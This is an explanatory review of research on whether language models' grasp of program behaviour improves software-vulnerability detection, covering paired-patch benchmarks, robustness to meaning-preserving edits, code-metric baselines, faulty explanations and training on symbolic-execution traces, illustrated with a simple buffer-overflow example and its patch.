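# Whether understanding program semantics helps language models find software vulnerabilities

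## What it means to understand a program and to find a vulnerability in it

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that someone could use to break its security, for instance to read private files or take over the machine the program runs on. Kaniewski, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Detecting Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models*, count more than 40,000 new entries for 2024 in CVE, the public catalog of known vulnerabilities. People have long searched for such flaws by reading code and running specialized tools on it. Since about 2020, researchers have also tried large language models, which are neural networks that learn from very large collections of text and source code. Kaniewski and colleagues found 227 studies of this approach up to June 2025, 106 of them from 2024.

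A model could do well at finding vulnerabilities by working out what the code does and where that goes wrong, or by recognizing surface patterns that are common in vulnerable code. The two methods are hard to tell apart on familiar code. They give different results on safe code that looks dangerous and on vulnerable code that looks ordinary.

### Text and behavior

A programming language has a syntax, the rules for which strings of characters count as a valid program, and a semantics, an account of what a valid program does. "Program semantics" means what a program does when it runs. For example, a text search can show whether a file contains the word `while`, which is a question of syntax, but not whether the loop ever stops, which is a question of semantics.

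*Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces* (Bayer, Zetzsche and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a C program that takes an unknown non-negative whole number and keeps subtracting two until it reaches zero. The program stops if the number is even, but an odd number eventually reaches one. Subtracting two from one wraps the value around to the top of its range, which is also odd, so the loop runs forever. Mistral Large 3, a 675-billion-parameter model, identified the wrapping but still concluded that the number must eventually reach zero.

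Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951 that if some programs have a certain property of behavior and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property. One such property is never writing outside the program's own memory. A tool can still be right about many programs, but on some it will miss a flaw, raise a false alarm or fail to give an answer. This limit also applies to language models, so it is useful to know which errors a detector makes and how often.

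A bug is a defect in code or its specification, and some bugs, such as a button in the wrong color, don't affect security. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's glossary entry *Software Vulnerability* covers only flaws that an attacker could exploit. Bojanova's *BF Software Security Concepts* connects bugs to vulnerabilities through a chain of causes. A bug makes one operation go wrong, the bad result feeds into the next operation, and the chain ends in an error that an attacker can use. For example, a missing input check may lead to an arithmetic overflow, then to a write past the end of a block of memory, and then to an attacker running code remotely. Fixing the initial bug resolves the vulnerability, but fixing a later step usually only mitigates it.

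### A function without a length check

The standard teaching case is a copy that ignores the size of its destination. MITRE's *CWE-120*, an entry in a public list of types of software weakness, calls it the "classic buffer overflow". Here is a small instance in C:

```c
void greet(const char *input) {
    char name[16];
    strcpy(name, input);
    printf("Hello, %s\n", name);
}
```

The function sets aside 16 bytes, copies a name into them and prints a greeting. A string in C ends with a zero byte, so 16 bytes have room for 15 characters. The library function `strcpy` copies everything through that zero byte, regardless of the destination's size. The name "Ada" fits, but a 40-character name takes 41 bytes, so the copy writes 25 bytes over whatever the program keeps next in memory. MITRE notes that such overflows generally lead to crashes and that attackers can often use them to run their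 own code.

A patch, meaning a change to the code that is supposed to remove a flaw, can be one line long:

```c
void greet(const char *input) {
    char name[16];
    if (strlen(input) >= sizeof(name)) return;
    strcpy(name, input);
    printf("Hello, %s\n", name);
}
```

And here is the original again under other names:

```c
void f(const char *a) {
    char b[16];
    strcpy(b, a);
    printf("Hello, %s\n", b);
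}
```

The patched version adds one line to the original and changes nothing else, but it behaves differently on every name of 16 characters or more. The renamed copy does the same as the original on every possible input, even though every line except the closing brace is different, so the renaming is a meaning-preserving change. A detector that follows meaning should therefore report the original and the renamed copy, and pass the patched version.

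The size of an edit does not predict its effect. If the programmer had typed `>` instead of `>=` in the new line, a name of exactly 16 characters would pass the length check, and the copy would still overflow by writing 17 bytes, one too many. Kaniewski and colleagues describe an error analysis in which models had trouble with such small changes of text that alter what the code does.

Researchers have built a paired test in which a model is given a vulnerable function and its patched version and must classify both correctly. A model that always answers "vulnerable" is right on half of the individual functions but on none of the pairs. Random guessing gets a quarter of the pairs right on average.

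Whether a missing check is a vulnerability can depend on code outside the function. In MITRE's own version of this example, the overflow arises if an attacker can influence the string. If every caller of `greet` passes the fixed word "guest", the missing check is a bug worth fixing before somebody adds a new caller, but nobody can exploit it today. A detector that is given only the function has to guess what the callers pass, and so does whoever wrote the label that researchers use to score it.

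### What older tools make of the example

Static analysis examines code without running it, and it can be shallow or deep. *Guidelines on Minimum Standards for Developer Verification of Software* (Black, Guttman and Okun, 2021) describes scanners ranging from simple tools that search for functions programmers should no longer use to tools that verify whether code faithfully implements a communication protocol. A scanner that searches for `strcpy` flags all three versions above, including the patched one, which is sound. A scanner that tracks the possible lengths of `input` clears the patched version.

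*The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (Manès, Han and colleagues, 2018) defines fuzzing as repeatedly running a program on generated inputs, many of them malformed. Testers usually combine it with sanitizers, which *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) describes as checks that a tool adds when it builds the program, so that a memory error shows up at once. A fuzzer would soon try a long name on `greet`, and the sanitizer would stop the program. The same would happen with the renamed copy, because renaming doesn't change how the program runs. Black and colleagues credit testing by execution with few false positives, if any. But a fuzzer can miss vulnerabilities, and finding nothing shows only that the inputs it tried were harmless. Even so, OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service for open-source projects, had found over 13,000 vulnerabilities in 1,000 projects by May 2025.

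Symbolic execution, which dates from the 1970s, follows a program's paths with unknown inputs in place of particular values. As Bailey and Nicholas (2025) describe in *Symbolic Execution in Practice*, the engine collects the conditions that an input must meet to reach each point and passes them to a constraint solver, which either finds values that meet all the conditions or shows that none exist. Let *n* be the length of the name. The copy in `greet` writes *n* + 1 bytes, so it overflows when *n* + 1 > 16, and the solver can return *n* = 16 as an example. In the patched version, the program reaches the copy only when *n* < 16. No number satisfies both conditions, so the engine has shown for all names at once that this overflow cannot happen. The drawback is that every branch that depends on unknown input can double the number of paths, so thirty such branches in a row can produce more than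 a billion.

A constraint solver judges all three versions of `greet` correctly because of what the code does, though nobody would say it understands `greet` as a programmer does. "Understanding" here means only this kind of measurable behavior: verdicts that change when the program's behavior changes and stay the same when only its text changes. It comes in degrees, and it can be tested without a theory of how a model works internally. Bayer and colleagues test it with 500 tasks, each pairing a C program with a property such as memory safety, and the model has to say whether the property holds. They first removed the comments from the programs because a model might read the answer there. Such precautions matter because a model can reach a correct verdict for many bad reasons.

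### Detecting, proving, exploiting, patching

Work on vulnerabilities involves four tasks, and skill at one of them is weak evidence of skill at the others.

Detecting a flaw means reporting that it exists and, preferably, where it is. Of the 227 studies that Kaniewski and colleagues reviewed, 156 treat detection as a yes-or-no question about a given piece of code, though in newer work agents increasingly search whole projects and run what they find. In the collection of Shi and colleagues, the median project has 613,227 lines of code, and the median repair changes seven.

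Proving a flaw means producing an input that visibly triggers it. For `greet`, any 16-character name works if the program runs with a sanitizer. *Antiproof* (2026) calls this a proof of vulnerability, but notes that the test may run with privileges no attacker would have, and that some real bugs, such as reading one byte too many, are hard to exploit on their own.

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) describes a vulnerability as "not yet an attack" and an exploit as what achieves a concrete result, such as unauthorized access to files. Writing an exploit requires precise knowledge of how memory is laid out while the program runs, as well as ways past modern systems' defenses, so it takes much more than reading source code. The skill is also useful to defenders, because a working exploit shows which flaws are most urgent.

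Patching means removing the flaw while the rest of the program keeps working. *PatchBench* (2026) warns that a patch may only suppress the crash that testers observed, or may break something that worked before. Putting `return;` on the first line of `greet` would stop the overflow, but the function would no longer greet anyone. The patch shown earlier silently ignores people with long names. Whether `greet` should shorten those names instead depends on what its maintainers want, which cannot be determined from the code alone.

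Studies use the word "detection" for different tasks, so comparing their results requires checking which task each one used. In *BountyBench* (2025), the Detect task requires the agent to write an exploit, which the evaluators then run against the current version of the software and a patched one. A success rate on that task has little in common with a success rate on yes-or-no questions. The organizers of the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US defense research agency DARPA, set the points for each task by how much developer time the result saves. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports that a patch earned up to six points, an input that proves a flaw up to two, and a correct judgment on somebody else's report at most one.

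### What a detector's scores mean

A detector's recall is the share of real vulnerabilities that it reports, and its precision is the share of its reports that are real vulnerabilities. A false positive is a report of a vulnerability that does not exist, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-vulnerable functions that the detector reports as vulnerable.

Precision depends heavily on how rare vulnerabilities are. Suppose 10 of 1,000 functions are vulnerable, and a detector has 90% recall and a 10% false-positive rate.

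| | Reported | Not reported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Sound | 99 | 891 | 990 |
| Total | 108 | 892 | 1,000 |

Nine of the 108 reports are true, a precision of about 8%. If a maintainer needs half an hour to read each report, finding the nine flaws takes 54 hours. In general, if *p* is the share of functions that are vulnerable, *r* is recall and *f* is the false-positive rate, precision equals *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*). When vulnerable functions are rare, precision depends mainly on *f*. Cutting *f* from 10% to 1% reduces the false reports to about ten and raises precision to nearly one half, whereas perfect recall with *f* still at 10% would add only one true report.

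On a test set of 500 vulnerable and 500 sound functions, the same detector makes 450 true reports and 50 false ones, so its precision is 90%. Precision on a balanced test is therefore weak evidence of precision in a real project until one corrects for the base rate.

Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, can mislead even more. The detector in the table is right 90% of the time, but one that never reports anything would be right 99% of the time. Bayer and colleagues faced a milder version of this problem. The property being checked held in about 80% of the verification tasks they drew from, so a model could have scored 80% by always answering that it held. They built a balanced set for that reason and scored programs with and without the property separately.

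### Three questions in one

"Does understanding help?" can mean several things, and the answers need not agree.

Asking whether understanding helps can mean asking whether a model that follows program behavior more closely reports more of the real flaws. Experiments can test this fairly directly by giving a model more knowledge of program behavior and measuring detection again. When Bayer and colleagues trained a small model on records of symbolic execution and let it reason step by step, its detection rate for violated properties rose by 17.9 percentage points. Those properties include whether a program stops, which often has no bearing on security, so even this result does not measure vulnerability detection directly.

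The question can also be whether understanding ever does harm, by lowering detection or adding false alarms. A search for `strcpy` never misses an overflow caused by `strcpy`, while a model that weighs the context can wrongly conclude that a real one is safe. Bayer and colleagues had a language model sort 1,069 violations that models had missed, and it classified 27% as cases where the model under test had identified the bug and then explained it away. Training on all the records made the model worse. The successful run, which used only records with a definite bug, still lowered accuracy on programs where the property held from 90.7% to 78.0%. That entire drop came from answers that ran out of space before reaching a verdict, so whether it counts as worse judgment or only as a failure to finish depends on how one scores an unfinished answer.

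Finally, it can mean whether better detection leaves the people who use software safer. Detector scores cannot settle this. Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models at the Intersection of Software Engineering and Software Security*, note that accuracy, recall and the false-positive rate leave out the work of sorting reports, whether anyone could exploit the flaw, and how long the repair takes. A true report protects users only after somebody has written a patch and they have installed it. Until then, it is at least as useful to an attacker as to a defender. *CWE-bench* (2026) states that an attacker needs only one vulnerability, while a defender has to find and fix all of them without breaking the software. If a program has 100 flaws and a detector has 90% recall, a defender who repairs everything it reports still leaves ten. An attacker using the same detector will find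 none of those ten if it misses the same flaws every time, but can expect to find nine of them if its misses are random on each run.

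## Tests of whether models follow meaning or surface patterns

Researchers have tested whether language models judge code to be vulnerable based on what it does or how it looks, mostly by showing them one function at a time. They have also compared the models with simple programs that count features of the code, and checked whether models that reached the right verdict also identified the real flaw in their explanations. Most models did poorly on these tests, partly because a single function often doesn't contain enough information for anyone to judge whether it is vulnerable.

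### Vulnerable functions and their patches

*LLMs Cannot Reliably Identify and Reason About Security Vulnerabilities (Yet?)* (Ullah, Han and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early test, SecLLMHolmes, built from 228 code scenarios, and used it to examine eight of the most capable models of the time. The models gave different answers to the same question on different runs, reasoned incorrectly, and did badly on code from real projects. However, the collection is small, with 33 pairs of vulnerable and repaired code.

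Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, applied the paired test on a larger scale with a collection called PrimeVul. GPT-4, reasoning step by step, got both functions right in 12.94% of the pairs. Ding and colleagues concluded that it was no better than guessing, and its score was below the 25% expected from flipping a coin for each function.

A model that favors one answer can score below a coin flip when it must classify both a vulnerable function and its patched version correctly. Suppose a detector ignores the code and reports any function as vulnerable with probability *p*. It gets both functions right with probability *p*(1 − *p*), which is 25% when *p* is 50% but only 9% when *p* is 90%. It has the same probability of getting both wrong by clearing the vulnerable function and reporting the patched one. Subtracting the share of pairs with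 both verdicts wrong from the share with both right gives zero on average for any such detector. Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, call this difference the net score.

They ran the largest paired test so far of recent models, with seven models that they reached through online services and 61 open ones of 1.5 to 36 billion parameters. All the code was in C or C++. Each model judged every function three times, and the majority verdict counted. These are the results for the seven on 1,000 pairs, in percent of pairs except for the last column:

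| Model | Both right | Both reported | Both cleared | Both wrong | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.7 | 53.3 | 27.1 | 1.9 | 0.63 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.1 | 81.9 | 5.1 | 1.9 | 0.67 |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.4 | 53.0 | 17.9 | 3.7 | 0.67 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17.3 | 67.0 | 10.0 | 4.7 | 0.66 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 8.2 | 67.4 | 18.8 | 5.6 | 0.61 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 10.2 | 41.1 | 45.3 | 3.4 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.7 | 44.3 | 23.7 | 11.2 | 0.59 |

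Many studies report only F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. On a test with equal numbers of vulnerable and patched functions, a detector that flags every function as vulnerable has an F1 of 0.67, the same as GPT-5.2. Across six collections of pairs, F1 correlated strongly with how often a model flagged both versions as vulnerable (a rank correlation of 0.86) and barely correlated with how many pairs it got right (0.16). Ranking models by F1 on such tests therefore largely ranks them by how readily they answer "vulnerable".

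In most pairs, the patch did not change the verdict. For 64 of the 68 models, the two verdicts agreed more often than they would have if the model had judged each function independently. For 37 models, the net score was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Cichoń and Dmitruk conclude that the text common to both versions determines the verdict.

The stronger models seldom gave different verdicts on the vulnerable and patched versions of the same code, but when they did, they were usually right. Claude Opus 4.8's verdicts differed in only about 20% of pairs, and in 90% of those both verdicts were correct. That share was 87% for Grok 4.3 and 65% for the much smaller Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-8B got more pairs right than Opus partly because it changed its answer more often, including in the wrong direction.

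Giving GPT-5.2 more room for reasoning, by raising its output limit from 1,024 to 32,768 tokens (words or parts of words), didn't clearly help. Its pair score on 90 pairs rose by 2.2 percentage points, well within the margin of error. Most of the pairs were public before the models' training, which could have inflated the scores but can't explain why they are low. However, Cichoń and Dmitruk used only one wording of the question, and stronger models have come out since.

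### Functions without their callers

A model that gives the same verdict on the vulnerable and patched versions of a function may lack the information it needs to tell them apart. In *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024) took 100 functions labeled as vulnerable from each of three popular collections: BigVul, Devign and DiverseVul. Two of the researchers independently read every function, its patch and, where there was one, its CVE report, which took more than 150 hours.

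Only 151 of the 300 functions were the source of a vulnerability. Many of the others had changed in the same patch for other reasons, such as a repaired function needing an extra argument. All 151 vulnerabilities depended on something outside the function. For example, one function divides by its argument `num_splits` and crashes if it is zero. As with `greet`, whether anyone can exploit this depends on what the callers pass. Most of the 151 depended either on arguments like this one or on what another function returns.

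PrimeVul was not in this sample. Its makers cleaned up the labels, but it draws on BigVul and DiverseVul and still presents functions without their surrounding code, so the criticism very probably applies to many of its pairs. Cichoń and Dmitruk accept that some pairs can't be decided from the function alone. They didn't measure how well people do on them, and the score a perfect reader would get is unknown.

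Missing context doesn't excuse every failure, however. A reader who knows nothing about the callers of `greet` can assume the worst about them, report the original and clear the patched version, because the new check sits inside the function. Patches often add code. In 87.5% of the pairs that Cichoń and Dmitruk tested internally, the patched version was longer. But the models had to say whether a function contained any vulnerability at all, and a patched function may be safe from the original flaw and still depend on its callers in some other way. A model that assumes the worst about those callers would report the function, so some of the "wrong" reports on patched code may be reasonable.

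Cichoń and Dmitruk also tested whether the models' internal activations distinguish vulnerable code from patched code. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads these activations instead of the model's answer, to score the vulnerable version of each pair higher than the patched one. On pairs of nearly equal length, it succeeded 78% of the time for the median model, compared with 64% for a classifier that used only word frequencies. The written verdicts of the six models they compared ranked the two versions correctly only 50% to 57% of the time, so the function's text contains usable information that the verdicts don't reflect. But the probe may not have detected the flaw itself. On 125 pairs where the patch had removed code, its success rate fell to 55%, which suggests that it had mostly learned to recognize the kind of code that patches add.

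The highest result by far comes from a 2026 system by Wang and Huang, cited by Cichoń and Dmitruk, which got 64% of 435 PrimeVul pairs right. The best published result for a single untuned model on any of these collections is about 22%. In Wang and Huang's system, several model agents first write down how the code is supposed to behave. This at least suggests that models can do more with the same function than they show when asked only for a verdict.

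Unlike a model shown only an isolated function, a coding agent can read the function's callers, look up what other functions return, build the program and try an input. A low score on isolated functions is good evidence that a model's quick verdicts depend on surface features, but very weak evidence of what the same model would find if it had the whole repository and could run the program.

Using programs short enough to show in full also avoids the problem of missing context. In *SV-TrustEval-C*, Li, Branco and colleagues (2025) started with 377 files from the Juliet Test Suite, a public collection of artificial C programs with known weaknesses. Each file has a safe and an unsafe version. They added branches around the code so that the flawed lines would run in some variants but not in others, and produced 9,401 multiple-choice questions. In some, the model had to say whether changing one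 part of a program would affect another. In the rest, it had to say whether an altered program would trigger a flaw, or which condition would prevent it.

The test covered eleven models, including GPT-4 Turbo and versions of Llama 3.1. The largest Llama, with 405 billion parameters, answered 69% of the questions about connections correctly but only 26% of those about the effects of changes. GPT-4 Turbo scored 63% and 31%, respectively. Each question had four answer choices, so guessing would score about 25%. Many models called a program unsafe even when the flawed lines were on a path that could never run, the same mistake a text search for `strcpy` would make. The models were given the whole program, so missing callers can't explain these errors.

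The models also had to answer within 50 tokens, too few to work through a program step by step, and Li, Branco and colleagues left out OpenAI's reasoning model o1 because it was too slow and expensive. The scores also depend on how readily a model gives a definite answer. When the researchers added worked examples, GPT-4 Turbo's score on choosing a safe repair fell from 31% to 1.5%, and they note that it often picked "unknown" on these questions. A few examples are unlikely to have destroyed an ability the model already had, so the drop probably has more to do with the format.

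Li, Branco and colleagues then showed a small Llama model the related versions together. Its score rose from 61% to 86% on the original Juliet programs but fell from 37% to 12% on the altered ones. They suspect that the model had seen Juliet's safe and unsafe programs side by side during training. That is plausible, but seeing two versions at once also makes it easier to spot where they differ. The fall may come from stricter scoring, because a model that gets each question right 37% of the time will get two in a row right only about 14% of the time.

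### Edits that leave behavior unchanged

The opposite test changes the code's text but not its behavior. In *Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection*, Li, Qi and colleagues (2025) studied 18 models, from 125 million parameters up to GPT-4 and GPT-5 Mini, and ran this test on a selection of the stronger ones. They rewrote functions from PrimeVul in four ways: splitting a compound condition into separate branches, negating a condition and rearranging its branches, replacing one kind of loop with another, and turning comparisons around. Applying each rewrite at every possible place turned 23,144 functions into 48,182 variants.

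The average performance loss ranged from 1.3% for split conditions to 15.8% for negated ones. Li, Qi and colleagues think negation does the most damage because it moves related pieces of code further apart. One small model, UniXcoder, lost only 0.1% on average, possibly because its original training included recognizing different presentations of the same code as equivalent. But it was no better than its peers at finding vulnerabilities.

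The researchers also replaced every variable name and text string with a neutral placeholder. This lowered the models' performance by only about 1% on average, with fewer false alarms and more missed flaws, so the models were not simply reacting to suggestive names. PDBERT, the best of the small models, had learned to predict which statements in a program depend on which others. This seems to have helped, since it did slightly better than every other fine-tuned model on new code. But its performance still fell by about 6.9% when the researchers removed line breaks, which almost never change what a C program does.

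In *Beyond True or False*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter test on ten models. They removed comments and names that gave away the answer from 100 Juliet programs. They then applied 26 kinds of change that preserve a program's meaning, such as renaming variables and adding code that never runs, while leaving the flawed lines as they were. A report of a flaw counted only if it gave the right cause. On this measure, the average F1 fell by 26.7 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped from 69 to 23 and Grok-4 from 69 to 24.

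The models did much better when the researchers told them which type of weakness to look for. Gemini 2.5 Pro then scored 96 on the original programs and 80 on the altered ones, and the average loss shrank to 14.5 points. Lu and colleagues attribute any loss to reliance on irrelevant features of the text. That is too strict, because ruling out code that never runs takes effort, and a careful human would also make more mistakes on a longer, messier program. The extra effort surely explains some of the drop from 69 to 23, but it is unlikely to explain all of it.

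These changes were not attacks, though somebody who wanted to slip a flaw past a detector could exploit the same sensitivity deliberately.

### Comparison with simple counts

A language model that understands code should find vulnerabilities better than a classifier that sees only simple measurements of the code. Weissberg, Pirch and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics*, tested this on PrimeVul, which contains 224,533 functions, 6,062 of them vulnerable. They calculated 23 code metrics for each function, such as the number of local variables, the depth of nested loops and the number of `goto` statements, and trained a conventional classifier on these numbers alone.

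The classifier reached an F1 of 20.3 on a scale of 0 to 100. The best of five fine-tuned language models, UniXcoder, reached 20.7, which is well within the margin of error. When given only the number of local variables, the classifier still kept more than 90% of its score. GPT-4o, which had no special training for the task, scored 5.3, barely above the 4.4 for random guessing. Risse and colleagues had also found, on their three collections, that a classifier given only word counts did about as well as the leading models.

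Two detectors can get equal scores while working in different ways. Weissberg and colleagues therefore tested four conditions that should hold if the language models use only what the metrics capture.

The first step was to check whether the models have the information at all. A simple linear formula could recover most of the metrics from a model's internal representation of a function. For UniXcoder, the formula accounted for 91% of the variation in the size of the syntax tree, a standard measure of code size.

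Adding the 23 metrics to the models' representations changed F1 by less than 0.14 points on average. If the models and the metrics picked up different signs of a vulnerability, combining them should have improved detection. The models' predictions were also correlated with the metrics, most strongly with those that were easiest to recover from the model.

Testing the last condition, cause and effect, required changing a function's metrics and observing the model's prediction. Artificial edits might have produced unnatural code, so the study used the previous and next versions of each function from the project's history. The change in metrics could account for 42% of the change in prediction for UniXcoder, 38% for PDBERT and 25% for LineVul, which have 125 million parameters each. For CodeGen 2.5 and StarCoder 2, which have about 7 billion each, the share was close to zero.

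Weissberg and colleagues nevertheless conclude that all five models work at about the same shallow level as the metrics. They argue that the two larger models probably rely on other simple features that the 23 metrics miss, because a model with a deeper analysis would have scored much better. The weakest step in this argument is the assumption that a deeper analysis could have scored much better on PrimeVul. That may be false if many of the dataset's functions can't be classified without seeing the code that calls them. They acknowledge this problem, writing that metrics do well partly because the context that would help a more complex model is missing.

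The evidence for the smaller models is better but not conclusive. Real edits change a function's size and behavior at the same time. The patch to `greet` adds a length check, a branch and more nodes to the syntax tree, so a model that responded only to the check would appear to respond to the metrics as well. Even for UniXcoder, more than half of the variation remains unexplained. The study does show that none of these models' PrimeVul scores are evidence that it understands code, because a program that doesn't read code at all can get the same score.

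### Correct verdicts with wrong explanations

A model can reach the right verdict by luck, so Lu and colleagues also graded the reasons models gave. They used 114 real vulnerabilities whose causes human experts had checked, and included the vulnerable and patched versions of each. Ten models judged all 228 pieces of code twice, once with a plain question and once with the type of weakness named. The models included Grok-4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1, Claude Sonnet 4 and several much smaller ones.

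Unlike most of the studies above, this one gave the models context for each function: its callers, the functions it calls, type definitions and relevant global variables. GPT-5 then compared each model's stated cause with the verified one. It had to reject explanations that named the wrong variable or check, or that contained nothing specific to the code. The researchers graded 400 of the explanations by hand and found that GPT-5 was wrong in about 9% of its rejections and 1.5% of its acceptances.

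Of 2,394 correct verdicts, 725 (30.3%) came with a wrong explanation. The share was 34.6% with the plain question and 26.1% when the prompt named the type of weakness. Even Grok-4, one of the better models, had a share of 30.5% with the plain question. Llama 3.1 8B was an extreme case, reporting more than 80% of the vulnerable functions but correctly explaining fewer than 10% of them.

In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly classified a function as vulnerable but misidentified the flaw. A call to `strncpy` could read past the end of a block of memory. The model described this use of `strncpy` as good practice and attributed the flaw to a later call to `sprintf`, so a developer who trusted the report would have repaired the wrong line.

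The models were right in 2,394 of 4,560 verdicts, or 52.5%, which is barely better than guessing. Many of the correct verdicts must therefore have been lucky, and it would be surprising if they all had good explanations. The 30.3% share with wrong explanations also counts correct verdicts on patched code, where there is no flaw left to explain. Among correctly reported vulnerabilities, the share may well be higher. A written explanation is direct evidence of whether the report would help a maintainer, but only indirect evidence of what the model responded to, because it isn't a reliable record of how the model reached its verdict.

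Lu and colleagues sorted the faulty explanations into 12 types. Misreadings of the code and logical errors were much more common than invented variables or functions. One of the most frequent errors was to collect evidence for a flaw and ignore evidence against it, such as a check that already prevents it. A model that does this will report both the original and the patched version as vulnerable, as happened in most of the paired tests. Here too, even the strongest models explained both versions correctly in fewer than 30% of pairs.

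This is the best available reply to the objection about missing context, because the models had the callers and still failed. The reply is incomplete because the researchers chose the context in advance with an automatic tool and left out samples longer than 16,384 tokens. The models also could not request more files or test their explanations. A model that wrongly blames `sprintf` will usually discover the mistake if it has to write an input that crashes the program.

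## Experiments that add knowledge of how programs behave

Experiments that give models knowledge of how programs behave have had mixed results. They test whether such knowledge helps more directly than low scores on existing models, which can't settle the question. Bayer and colleagues improved performance with records of symbolic execution, but the gain depended on choosing the records carefully and giving the model room to reason. Other ways of adding knowledge have produced smaller gains, and some have made models perform worse.

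The idea predates today's large models. *Do Language Models Learn Semantics of Code?* (Steenhoek, Rahman and colleagues, 2023) examined which parts of a function most influenced the verdicts of small fine-tuned models. These parts only weakly matched the statements that can cause bugs, and didn't match the paths that lead to bugs at all. When the researchers marked the relevant statements in the input, detection improved in 11 of 16 combinations of model and dataset. *TRACED* (Ding, Steenhoek and colleagues, 2023) trained a model on source code together with inputs and records of what the program did with them. The model predicted program behavior and detected vulnerabilities better than models trained on text alone. Both studies tested models on isolated functions, so the doubts about missing context apply to them too.

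### What models miss in short C programs

Bayer and colleagues took their 500 tasks from SV-COMP 2025, a competition for tools that verify programs. The tasks cover five properties, with 100 tasks for each: memory safety, no integer overflow, termination, no data races (unsafe simultaneous use of the same memory), and never reaching a function that signals an error. Half of the programs violate the property they are checked for. The competition's verification tools established the right answers, so the labels are much more reliable than labels inferred from patches.

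Bayer and colleagues first tested 14 models without a separate reasoning step. Claude Opus 4.7 did best and correctly identified 98.3% of the safe programs and 92.0% of the violations. Four models found fewer than half of the violations, but every model correctly identified at least 84% of the safe programs. Model size was a poor predictor of performance. GPT-OSS 20B found 84.1% of the violations, while Mistral Large 3, with more than 30 times as many parameters, found 50.2%.

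In one run of all 14 models, 1,069 of the wrong answers were missed violations and only 148 were false alarms. In the paired tests, by contrast, most models reported too many flaws. How readily a model reports a flaw seems to depend a good deal on the question, which may explain the difference. In this run, the models had to check for one named property and answer "OKAY" if the program had only other problems, whereas in the paired tests they had to say whether a function contained any vulnerability.

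Almost every model missed a larger share of violations in longer programs. Qwen3-32B found 90.0% of them in programs of up to 25 lines but only 32.1% in programs of 101 to 200 lines. Even Claude Opus 4.7 fell to 77.7% in the longer group. Accuracy on safe programs hardly changed with length, so a model that misses more violations in longer programs can still look reliable if most of the code it checks is safe. None of the programs had more than 400 lines, which is very short for real software.

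Claude Opus 4.7 also sorted the missed violations by cause. In 44% of cases, the model never considered the input or path that triggers the violation. Another 19% came from faulty reasoning, and 8% from confusing what a program can do with what it must do, such as concluding that a loop must end because it can end.

The 27% in which a model saw the bug but dismissed it are a different kind of failure. In one example, a program reserves 40 bytes for a record and then writes 41 bytes of zeros into it. Devstral 2, a 123-billion-parameter model, worked out both sizes correctly. It then called the extra byte acceptable because it would land in memory the program could still use, so nothing would crash. That may well be true in practice, but the question was whether every write stays inside its object. The model understood what the program does but judged it by the wrong standard, and it is not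 clear that more knowledge of program behavior would correct that.

### Training on records of proven bugs

Bayer and colleagues used Soteria, an open-source symbolic execution engine, to collect data on how programs behave. From a public collection of over 14 million C files, they kept about a million that needed no other files and ran Soteria on each. Most runs failed or produced nothing useful, often because Soteria can't yet read every variety of C. About 34,000 produced a usable trace, which records the statements executed, the state of memory, the conditions on each path and any error.

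One trace from the training data covers a program that reads a variable before giving it a value. The log lists the variable as uninitialized, shows the `if` statement that reads it, gives the exact position of the error and ends with the label "manifest". This label means Soteria proved that the error occurs on every possible input. The bug was manifest in 3,208 traces. In others, Soteria found an error on some path but couldn't show that it always occurs, and many traces contained no error.

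The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to predict the text of these traces, just as it had originally learned from ordinary text. Nobody labeled anything by hand, and training on the 3,208 manifest bugs took about ten minutes on eight processors. They tested the result on the same 500 tasks, with and without the model's step-by-step reasoning mode. These are the main results, in percent:

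| Further training | Violations found, no reasoning | Violations found, reasoning | Safe programs cleared, no reasoning | Safe programs cleared, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.4 | 48.0 | 90.7 | 85.4 |
| 3,208 manifest bugs | 56.7 | 67.3 | 80.0 | 78.0 |
| 754 manifest and 4,294 possible bugs | 50.2 | 62.2 | 83.7 | 78.7 |
| All 34,495 traces | 39.9 | 48.4 | 83.8 | 77.9 |
| The 3,208 C files without traces | 40.2 | not run | 87.4 | not run |

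Training on the C files alone lowered detection from 49.4% to 40.2%, while training on Soteria's traces of the same files raised it to 56.7%. The improvement therefore did not come from seeing more C code. The best result, 67.3%, came with reasoning turned on, but the researchers never tested the model trained on C files that way, so this result has no matching control.

The effect of the amount of data is harder to determine because, as Bayer and colleagues acknowledge, the larger training sets also contained a smaller share of manifest bugs. Detection without reasoning fell steadily as the set grew, to 39.9% with all the traces. Nobody has tested training on 1,000 or 10,000 traces of manifest bugs. The third row of the table suggests that possible bugs are useful too, since a set with fewer than a quarter as many manifest bugs still raised detection with reasoning from 48.0% to 62.2%. Adding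 unfinished analyses and traces without errors removed the benefit.

Training and reasoning together raised detection by 17.9 points, while training alone raised it by 7.3 and reasoning alone lowered it by 1.4. Bayer and colleagues suggest that training taught the model what to look for and reasoning gave it space to apply this. In one program, a loop searches an array of 1,024 numbers for a zero. If there is none, the loop reads one number past the end before its check can stop it. The original model labelled the program safe in all eight attempts. After training, the model followed the counter to 1,024, identified the extra read and answered correctly in all four attempts with reasoning.

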